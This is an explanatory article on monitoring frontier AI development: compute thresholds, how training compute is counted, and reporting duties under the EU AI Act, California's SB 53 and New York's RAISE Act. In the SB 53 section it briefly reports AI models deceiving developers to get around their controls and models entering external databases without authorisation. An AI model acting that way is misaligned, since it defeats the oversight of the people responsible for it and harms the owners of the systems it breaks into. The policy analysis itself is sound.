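# Compute thresholds and the monitoring of AI projects, including projects that withhold safety information

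## What monitoring AI development means and where the idea came from

Monitoring AI development means finding out who is building advanced AI systems, checking those projects against a safety standard, and acting when a project falls short. Some governments have begun to do this, some companies submit to parts of it voluntarily, and several researchers have proposed international versions modelled on nuclear inspection. Most designs start with the amount of computation a project uses for training, because a leading model needs thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to detect than a project's research ideas.

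The case for monitoring AI development starts with the limits of voluntary caution. Suppose a company holds a model back for a year because it cannot show that the model is safe. If a rival trains an equally capable model in that time and skips the tests, the public faces the danger anyway, and the careful company has lost its lead. Anthropic used this argument in February 2026 when it gave up an implied promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. It warned in its new policy that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep training, but it is a fair description of what one company's restraint can and cannot achieve.

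### Chips, training and tests

Current AI models learn from examples through training, which adjusts their internal numbers, called weights, until they perform well. Developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, housed in data centres, which are large buildings full of networked computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that pre-training, the stage that needs the most computation, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Post-training, which needs less computation, then refines the model for particular uses. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations across both stages, and it is harder to determine than this definition suggests.

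Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less equipment than training it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but only a single cluster of a few GPUs to run. The weights of the top openly released models take up about one terabyte, so anyone who holds them can copy them, and a state could not easily prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. A monitoring body (a regulator, an intelligence service or an international agency) therefore has its best chance of tracking a project during training, because training takes place in a large building that can be watched, while the finished model may exist only as a file.

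Developers try to determine whether a model is dangerous with dangerous-capability tests. A tester might check, for instance, whether the model gives a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. A safety framework is a developer's written account of the severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. It also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be once people are using it.

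### Karnofsky's proposal

The idea that governments should monitor AI development in general is older than the idea that they should look for dangerous projects. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) argued that governments knew too little to make good policy, and proposed public investment in measuring what AI systems can do and how they affect society. It suggested, for example, comparing countries' research strengths by counting publications.

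Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had a more adversarial task in mind. In a short essay of December 2022, Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, compared AI developers to racers crossing a minefield in which a single mine could endanger everyone. The essay takes for granted that very powerful AI could arrive this century, that such systems might pursue dangerous aims of their own, and that developers might be unable to tell. Its answer has several strands, among them safety research and deals between companies. The strand on global monitoring runs as follows:

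1. Researchers develop a reasonable set of tests for whether an AI system might be dangerous.
2. The leading companies commit not to build or deploy a system that the tests mark as dangerous. Karnofsky expected such a promise to be hard to break, even if some people inside the company wanted to.
3. New companies feel pressure to promise the same, because a refusal would put off employees and investors.
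4. Governments write similar principles into regulation and enforceable treaties.
5. States look for the projects that remain outside, including projects abroad.

Karnofsky compared the last step to monitoring nuclear weapons programmes. The United States already watches for signs of foreign weapons programmes without asking permission, and it could do the same for AI projects "using huge amounts of compute" that have not volunteered information about their safety practices. Efforts to stop such a project could range from threatened sanctions to cyberwarfare or military attack, which raises problems between states that go well beyond AI.

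The test in step five covers only huge projects that do not explain their safety work. It excludes all small projects, which is reasonable only as long as small projects cannot build dangerous systems.

### An agency with informal authority

*Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022), a longer companion essay, assigns monitoring to a hypothetical International AI Agency (IAIA). The name echoes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. In the essay's scenario, a company called Magma expects that within a year it will build transformative AI, meaning AI able to automate most of the work that advances science and technology. The IAIA tracks such projects and acts to censure or shut down dangerous ones.

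Karnofsky left the agency's legal form open. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty body. It would rely mainly on informal legitimacy, hiring excellent people and making well-argued recommendations that governments would follow by default. Stronger measures could back this up. A legislature might authorise its government in advance to act on the agency's formal recommendations, or the large suppliers of computing power might favour projects that the agency endorses.

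What the agency can see depends on its legal form. A nonprofit monitors with the company's permission and help, so it learns what the company agrees to show. A regulator has legal backing and can insist on access. An intelligence service needs neither permission nor cooperation, but it works from outside and has to infer what the company is doing. Karnofsky's scenario mostly avoids the hard cases because it assumes that Magma and the agency mean well and trust each other, an assumption he calls relatively rosy.

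A company may have a safety reason for not answering a question about safety, so its silence is not necessarily suspicious. Karnofsky advised careful developers to share some information only selectively, since details of what a system can do might spur a reckless rival, and a rival that obtained stolen weights would have the system itself. Advice on avoiding dangerous AI can also overlap with advice on building powerful AI. A monitoring body therefore needs a confidential way to receive safety information.

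Others have since taken up the idea of an agency. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a body with the same initials that would have safeguards and monitoring, along with an agreement to register advanced chips and audit them at random.

### How the early steps worked out

Steps two to four have partly happened. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. California, New York and the European Union have since moved to require such frameworks from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day.

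The tests in step one have turned out to be a weaker foundation. Anthropic found that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls this a "grey zone". Karnofsky had by then joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its framework, which removed the implied promise to pause. So the expectation in step two, that a company would find it hard to go back on its word, failed at the company that had done most to popularise such promises. Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these frameworks.

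Under Anthropic's old framework, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher danger lines could have forced the company to stop or slow down. In the same account, Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though in his view the company had not made unreasonable calls. If a company that takes these risks seriously feels that pressure, a monitoring body should not rely on developers' own test results alone.

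People also disagree over whether monitoring by consent could ever be enough. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the company's main justification for the change as a collective action problem. On that view, developers might slow down if they could be sure that others would too, and inspections would provide that assurance. Karnofsky rejects that view. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he argued that too many developers do not want to slow down at all, and that some would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal as a better chance to win. He has an interest in the question, since he works at Anthropic and his wife co-founded it. But one capable developer of the sort he describes would be enough to defeat a system of invited inspections, because it would not invite inspectors. He concluded that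 low risk requires government policy, with the same rules for everyone.

Companies continue to offer access in the meantime. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps towards them by Anthropic, which Amodei leads. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles, one of which is to embed evaluators in companies with access like an employee's. Evaluators invited by a company may do the same work as evaluators required by law, but the company can ask the invited ones to leave.

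### The parts of a regime

Any monitoring regime has to define five things, and proposals often confuse them with one another. The *standard* is what a project must satisfy. The *trigger* is what brings a project under scrutiny, such as crossing a compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies). The *report* is what the project tells the monitoring body about itself. An *outside signal* is evidence from another source, such as chip purchases or electricity use, that a dangerous or unreported project may exist. The *response* is what happens to a project that fails the standard or will not cooperate.

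*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the regulation of frontier AI into three building blocks: safety standards, visibility for regulators, and compliance. Visibility includes both disclosure by companies and protection for whistleblowers. A company controls what it discloses but not what a whistleblower passes on, so a monitoring body can verify the company's report only if it can compare it with information from a whistleblower or a similar source.

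| Part | Karnofsky | Anderljung and colleagues | Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Tests for whether a system might be dangerous | Risk assessment, outside scrutiny, rules for deployment | No training above a compute threshold |
| Trigger | Huge compute and no volunteered safety information | Very large training compute, as a first filter | Chip clusters above a certain size |
| Report | Safety information from companies, voluntary at first | Registration and disclosure to a regulator | Monitoring of chips inside consolidated data centres |
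| Outside signal | State intelligence, as with nuclear programmes | Whistleblowers | Chip production, suspicious data traffic, intelligence work |
| Response | Sanctions, cyberwarfare, military attack | Penalties and licensing | Diplomatic and economic pressure, threat of force |

Under Barnett's design, a project breaks the rules by crossing the compute threshold. For Anderljung and colleagues, a large amount of compute only identifies models that deserve a closer look, so a project described as "over the threshold" has not necessarily broken a rule. Training compute alone does not show whether a project is dangerous or safe. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ operations as a first filter in 2023, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in remarks that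 appeared in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Triggers could also use measures other than compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text. Each laboratory would stay below a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a set milestone.

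### Three kinds of project

Developers must report projects above a certain size, but the monitoring body knows more about some of these projects than others. A project can be declared and open, declared but withholding, or undeclared. A developer is withholding if it fails to share safety information that it has, or should have, when that information is requested, required by law or expected by custom. A project is undeclared if the developer should have reported it but did not.

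Quillback is an invented company in a country with a compute threshold. In spring it plans a training run above the threshold and declares it to the regulator, reporting where the chips are and how large the run will be. It also runs the project openly, publishing a safety framework and letting outside testers try the model.

In autumn, a test of the model's skill at cyberattacks produces a worrying result. The regulator asks for the full record, but Quillback sends only a one-page summary, citing trade secrets. The project is still declared, so the regulator knows whom to ask and where the chips are, but Quillback is now withholding safety information. The refusal does not change how dangerous the model is, and how much the regulator can infer from it depends on what else could explain it.

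The following year, Quillback trains a second model on chips that a subsidiary rents abroad, and reports nothing. This project is undeclared, even though the regulator has a record of the company's first one. The regulator has no document to question or refusal to interpret, so it will learn of the run only through an outside signal, such as a chip order too large for the subsidiary's stated business or an employee who talks. If Quillback then files a late report, the project becomes declared, and whether it counts as open depends on what the report contains.

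Quillback also trains a small model to sort invoices and tells nobody. The training uses far less compute than the threshold, so Quillback doesn't have to report it, and the model does not count as an undeclared project. If a regulator counted such models as undeclared projects, it would have to suspect every firm that owns a few GPUs.

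## How training compute is counted

A compute threshold is useful only if a developer and a regulator can reach roughly the same total for the same model. The total is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, each an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Developers estimate it from the model's design or from the time the chips spent training it, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method.

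### Two estimates

Most language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If the model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token, the design gives a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Text that goes through the model twice counts twice. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

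Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 4.05 × 10¹¹ times 1.56 × 10¹³ is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives the same figure for pre-training. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so P, the parameter count, has to include only the parameters active for one token. Using the total can make the estimate several times too high.

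The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because the chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Its chips have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an Nvidia H100, and the developer expects 40% utilisation.

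1. Each chip delivers 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
2. The run therefore needs 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.
3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is about 2.9 million chip-days.
4. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 29,000 chips.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs a tenth of that, or 2,900 chips for the same 100 days.

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling, the larger run draws about 41 megawatts and the smaller one about 4. An average American home draws 1.2 kilowatts, so the larger run uses as much power as roughly 34,000 homes and the smaller one as much as 3,400. A developer who spreads the smaller run over 300 days needs fewer than 1,000 chips and about 1.4 megawatts. A threshold in FLOP therefore does not correspond to any fixed size of building.

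The two methods rarely agree exactly. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The hardware method tends to count everything the chips did, including work that a regulator may not want to include, so they suggest treating its result as a ceiling. They propose that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product) as the official number, which would typically be within about 20% of either estimate. The Commission is less demanding and lets a developer choose its method, so long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

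### What belongs in the total

Neither formula specifies which computation to count. A developer may have abandoned three training runs before one worked, used another model to write part of the training text, and then spent months on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training compute. They argue that a threshold on the wider total has no empirical basis, because the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training. Fine-tuning also used little compute in the large models they knew of, usually around 1% of the pre-training amount and at most about 14%. Many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so measuring every version would be a great burden.

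Post-training can no longer be assumed to be a small part of training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that it took about 20% of the compute budget for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff of Google DeepMind, reported that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute had been growing four to five times a year. Reasoning training can't keep growing that fast for long, but even a short period of such growth would mean that a count of pre-training alone misses a large part of training compute.

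Lawmakers, by contrast, have mostly included post-training. California's SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU's AI Act counts compute from all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, and the Commission's guidelines address these activities case by case. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, gave a number of operations but no rules for counting them. Epoch AI says it simply adds pre-training and post-training compute.

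The EU approach differs most from the American order on synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written. The Commission wants developers to count the compute used to generate this data, including discarded samples, so a company that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten counts the compute for all 100. Epoch AI estimated that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training compute. But the Commission exempts synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. This exemption is practical, but it also means that a company could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

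Distillation leaves a larger gap in the count. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, and the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. If the law covers the larger model, someone reports that compute separately. But no one has to report it when a company keeps the larger model in-house under a law that covers only models on the market, or when the larger model belongs to someone outside the law's reach. The Commission also excludes reward models, which score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning, although Epoch AI argues that their quality largely determines what such training achieves.

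Failed runs are less disputed. In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, would exclude discarded branches because nothing from them ends up in the final model. The Commission reaches a similar result by leaving out experiments that improved the model only through what the staff learned. Both also exclude recomputation, in which the chips repeat some calculations to save memory, so a developer using the hardware method has to subtract it.

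If a developer merges the weights of several models, the Commission counts the compute used to train all of them. Erben and colleagues point out that two merged models take twice as much compute to train as one without being twice as capable, so this rule can push a fairly ordinary model over a threshold. The Forum would add up compute only for models that a developer has trained together, at least in part, and not for separate models that merely work side by side, such as a chatbot and its safety filter.

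Precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, also affects how many chips a run needs. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, typically about twice as fast with 8 bits as with 16. The Commission and the Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. On the chips in the worked example, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 8 bits would need only about 14,500 chips for 100 days, but the reported total would be the same as in 16 bits.

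| Does it count? | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, as Epoch AI describes it |
| Synthetic data | Yes, unless public | Silent | No, as Epoch AI describes it |
| Failed experiments | No | Silent | Silent |
| Training of a distilled model's parent | No | Silent | Silent |
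| Training of merged models | Yes | Silent | Silent |

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's finished model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold for a new model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large. If the original developer does the further training, all of it counts as part of the same model.

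### One model, two totals

Some disagreements about whether a model exceeds a compute threshold arise because jurisdictions set different thresholds. Llama 3 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU threshold and below California's. A model can also be above or below the same threshold depending on how its training compute is counted.

Quillback, the invented company from the previous section, uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and 0.8 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning. Generating private synthetic text takes another 2 × 10²⁴, the same share of pre-training as for phi-4. The EU method gives a total of 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over the EU threshold. If a regulator used the same threshold but counted only pre-training and post-training, as under Biden's order, the total would be 8.8 × 10²⁴, which is below it. Quillback could also get below the threshold in the EU by publishing the synthetic text.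 Even if it didn't, its honest estimate might have been below the threshold, given a tolerance of 30%.

The definition of training compute can greatly change the total. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues calculate that it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would leave out more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because the moves it produced were useful mainly to the program at that stage of its training.

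AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so none of these laws would have covered it. But reinforcement learning for language models works similarly, in that the model produces many attempts and then learns from them. The more of a model's training works this way, the more its compute total depends on whether the compute used to generate the attempts is counted.

Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method is not critical, because the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year and would soon put them clearly above the thresholds. That argument was reasonable in 2024, but it is less convincing now that most of this year's Claude models are below 10²⁶. For a model close to a threshold, a rule about synthetic data can determine its legal status.

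### Why regulators count compute at all

Heim and Koessler base their case for training compute on six features. The most important is that compute tracks a model's capability, and therefore its risk. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as its training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. Fewer errors usually mean a more capable model, which can do more damage if it is misused or if many people rely on it. Because each of these links is imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk and want it used only as a first filter. Tests of the model's capabilities would then determine which safeguards it needs.

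Tests of a model's capabilities indicate its risk better than training compute does, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, because a run that uses tens of thousands of chips needs a plan and a budget. A regulator can then ask for tight security around the weights before training produces them.

Outsiders can also check a developer's compute figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it can confirm this without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. This is an advantage over capability tests, though a weaker one when the developer owns its data centre, because no outside provider has a second set of records.

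Training runs that use more compute cost more, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, counting only chip rental at a price they call optimistic. But as chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold slowly reaches smaller firms.

The other two features are that compute is easy to measure and hard to game. It is a single number, and a developer that cuts it while using the same methods gets a weaker model. A developer might instead lower its score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable. I would put more weight on the words "the same methods" than Heim and Koessler do,

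 because distillation and published synthetic data both lower the official count without weakening the model. How hard the number is to game depends on the accounting rules as much as on the physics.

### Quantities that are easy to confuse with it

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, while a chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. If it ran at that speed for a week, it would complete about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

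Cluster capacity is also a rate, the combined peak speed of the chips at a site. Biden's order had a separate reporting rule for large clusters, regardless of how they were used. The 29,000 chips in the worked example could be used for 100 days to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP or to answer customers' questions. A monitoring body can work out from a site's capacity the largest training run that would fit there, but not whether anyone has carried it out.

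Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the parameters are not adjusted afterwards. At that rate, processing about 47 trillion tokens with Llama 3 405B, three times the number it was trained on, would take as much compute as pre-training it. Compute used to serve customers does not count toward the model's own total. But if a developer uses the model to generate private training data for a successor, that compute counts toward the successor's total under the EU guidelines.

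A company uses much more compute in total than any single training run does. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for about 70 runs of 10²⁶ operations, even at $140 million each, double Heim and Koessler's figure. The same budget also covers experiments, failed runs and serving customers, and a per-model threshold captures little of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the allocation of compute across the company as a separate item to publish.

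### Estimates from outside

Leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 reported, so most public figures are estimates. When a developer publishes a model's size and the number of training tokens, anyone can estimate the compute from those two figures. Partial disclosure also helps. For example, Meta reported about 9,000 steps for one stage of Llama 3 405B's fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues assumed 16,000 samples per step and 1,000 tokens per sample, and estimated 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of pre-training compute. Their batch size was a guess, but even if it was wrong by a factor of three, fine-tuning would still be a small share.

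Without such disclosures, the errors in an outside estimate multiply. Suppose an analyst is wrong by a factor of 1.5 about the number of chips, 1.5 about the length of the run and 1.3 about utilisation. If all three errors point the same way, the total is off by nearly a factor of three. A wrong guess about precision can double that to almost six, when the EU and California thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

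In a LessWrong comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov recalled having guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 50,000 H100 chips' worth of compute. After Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models, Nesov considered a total four times smaller and now guesses 16-bit arithmetic on about 25,000 chips' worth. The hardware estimate fell by half while the operation count fell by three quarters, because the chips do half as many operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The original guess was fairly good for someone trying to find the data center, but it gave the wrong answer on whether a model was over a legal threshold.

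Outside estimates may also omit compute that EU law counts. Epoch AI's figures include pre-training and post-training but not the compute used to generate synthetic data, so its estimate for a model can be sound and still be lower than the EU total.

Analysts can also estimate training compute from a model's test scores, based on how much compute a model with similar scores would normally need. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use this method to find models that do unusually well for their reported compute. But it would overestimate the compute used by an efficient developer, and Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家. A regulator who relied on this method would have trouble telling a company with better algorithms from one that had under-reported its compute.

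## Where laws set the threshold and what developers must report

A compute total has legal consequences only when a law attaches a duty to it. That duty can require a developer to disclose that a project exists, how much compute it uses, or how the developer handles safety, including its tests, safeguards and accidents. A developer can make one of these disclosures without the others. For example, it can publish its safety practices without revealing that a new training run has begun, or tell a regulator the size of the run without describing the tests. The disclosures also become possible at different times, since a developer can report a planned run before training starts but has test results only once a model exists.

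### The American order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set reporting rules for companies that were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to. They had to tell the federal government about the training, the security around it, who held the weights and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Such models need little compute but might still help somebody design a pathogen.

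The order also set a separate threshold for hardware. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total power, whether or not a large training run was under way. That is about 100,000 of the chips in the previous section's worked example, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at 40% utilisation. A developer that used 29,000 of those chips for 100 days would have had to report the run but not the cluster.

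In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make these reports routine. Companies would have reported every quarter on any covered training run or cluster they had or planned within six months, and then answered the bureau's questions. The department never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his administration's first day (Mondaq, 2026). The federal scheme that followed in 2026 is voluntary.

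### The European Union

Among laws now in force, the EU's AI Act comes closest to what the 2023 order attempted. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious harm that spreads widely through the European market. The threshold doesn't depend on the company's revenue. Article 52 requires the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model exceeds the threshold or the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first.

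Developers plan large runs well ahead, so the deadline will usually fall before training ends. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider should estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run begins and notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notice must show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means giving a compute figure. The Commission therefore learns of the project and its size while the developer can still change its plans.

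A provider can contest the presumption in the same notice, but it must show that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the full duties apply. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can consider the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and how many businesses use the model, so it can designate a small model that performs unusually well. But the Commission has to know about the model first, and it receives no automatic notice of models below the threshold. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including training compute,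 and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four further duties for providers of systemic-risk models: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing risks, reporting incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity. The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. A company that signs the Code gives the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each covered model around the time of release. It also agrees to report incidents within a deadline that depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for lesser harms to health, rights, property or the environment.

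Most of what developers report stays with the Commission, because it must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. But the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, so the public should learn that a model is over the threshold, though not necessarily by how much.

### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one and intends to exceed that threshold. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

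Large frontier developers have three main reporting duties:

- They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe, among other things, how they identify dangerous capabilities, secure unreleased weights and manage risks from using their own models internally.
- When they release a frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
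- Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing.

A smaller frontier developer has far fewer obligations. Its transparency report needs to include only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. It must still report critical safety incidents, and it may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The revenue test counts sales but not money raised from investors, so a laboratory with $5 billion in investment and no product could pay for dozens of training runs above the compute threshold without having to publish a safety framework.

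The transparency report is due only when the developer deploys the model, and the law does not count access given mainly for development or evaluation as deployment. A company could finish a model in January and use it internally all year without having to produce a transparency report on it. The quarterly summaries partly fill that gap because they cover internal use. They are the only routine safety reports that California may receive about a model before anyone outside the company can use it.

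The definition of "critical safety incident" is also narrower than the term suggests. A developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It must report unauthorised access to the model's weights only if the access results in death or injury, so theft alone would not require a report.

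The same problem arises when models break into computer systems. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, note that models have exploited unknown software flaws and entered external databases without authorisation. SB 53 does not list unauthorised entry into someone else's database as a separate category of reportable incident, so a developer would have to report such an intrusion only if it fitted one of the listed categories.

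Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from employees are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from published documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

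The state can also get information from employees. A frontier developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general or a federal authority. For these reports, the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers any *foundation model* (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), not just those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A safety researcher at a frontier developer is therefore protected when warning about one of its smaller models, even though the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on that model.

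SB 53 does not require developers to report a training run or its compute. The threshold determines which developers have duties under the law, but each developer calculates its own total and does not have to show it to anyone. Singer and colleagues write that California still has choices to make, including which companies the law should cover. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

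Outsiders can't reliably tell today which models exceed the legal thresholds, so they have to estimate. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On that count, California's main duties would apply to two companies, and the EU's presumption would cover about eighteen models.

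### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law has the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's and requires nearly the same framework and transparency report (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Unlike California's law, it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, exempts academic research at universities, and has no whistleblower provisions (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026).

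New York also requires a form of registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. It does not have to list any models, data centres or compute figures, so the office can use it to identify developers but not their projects.

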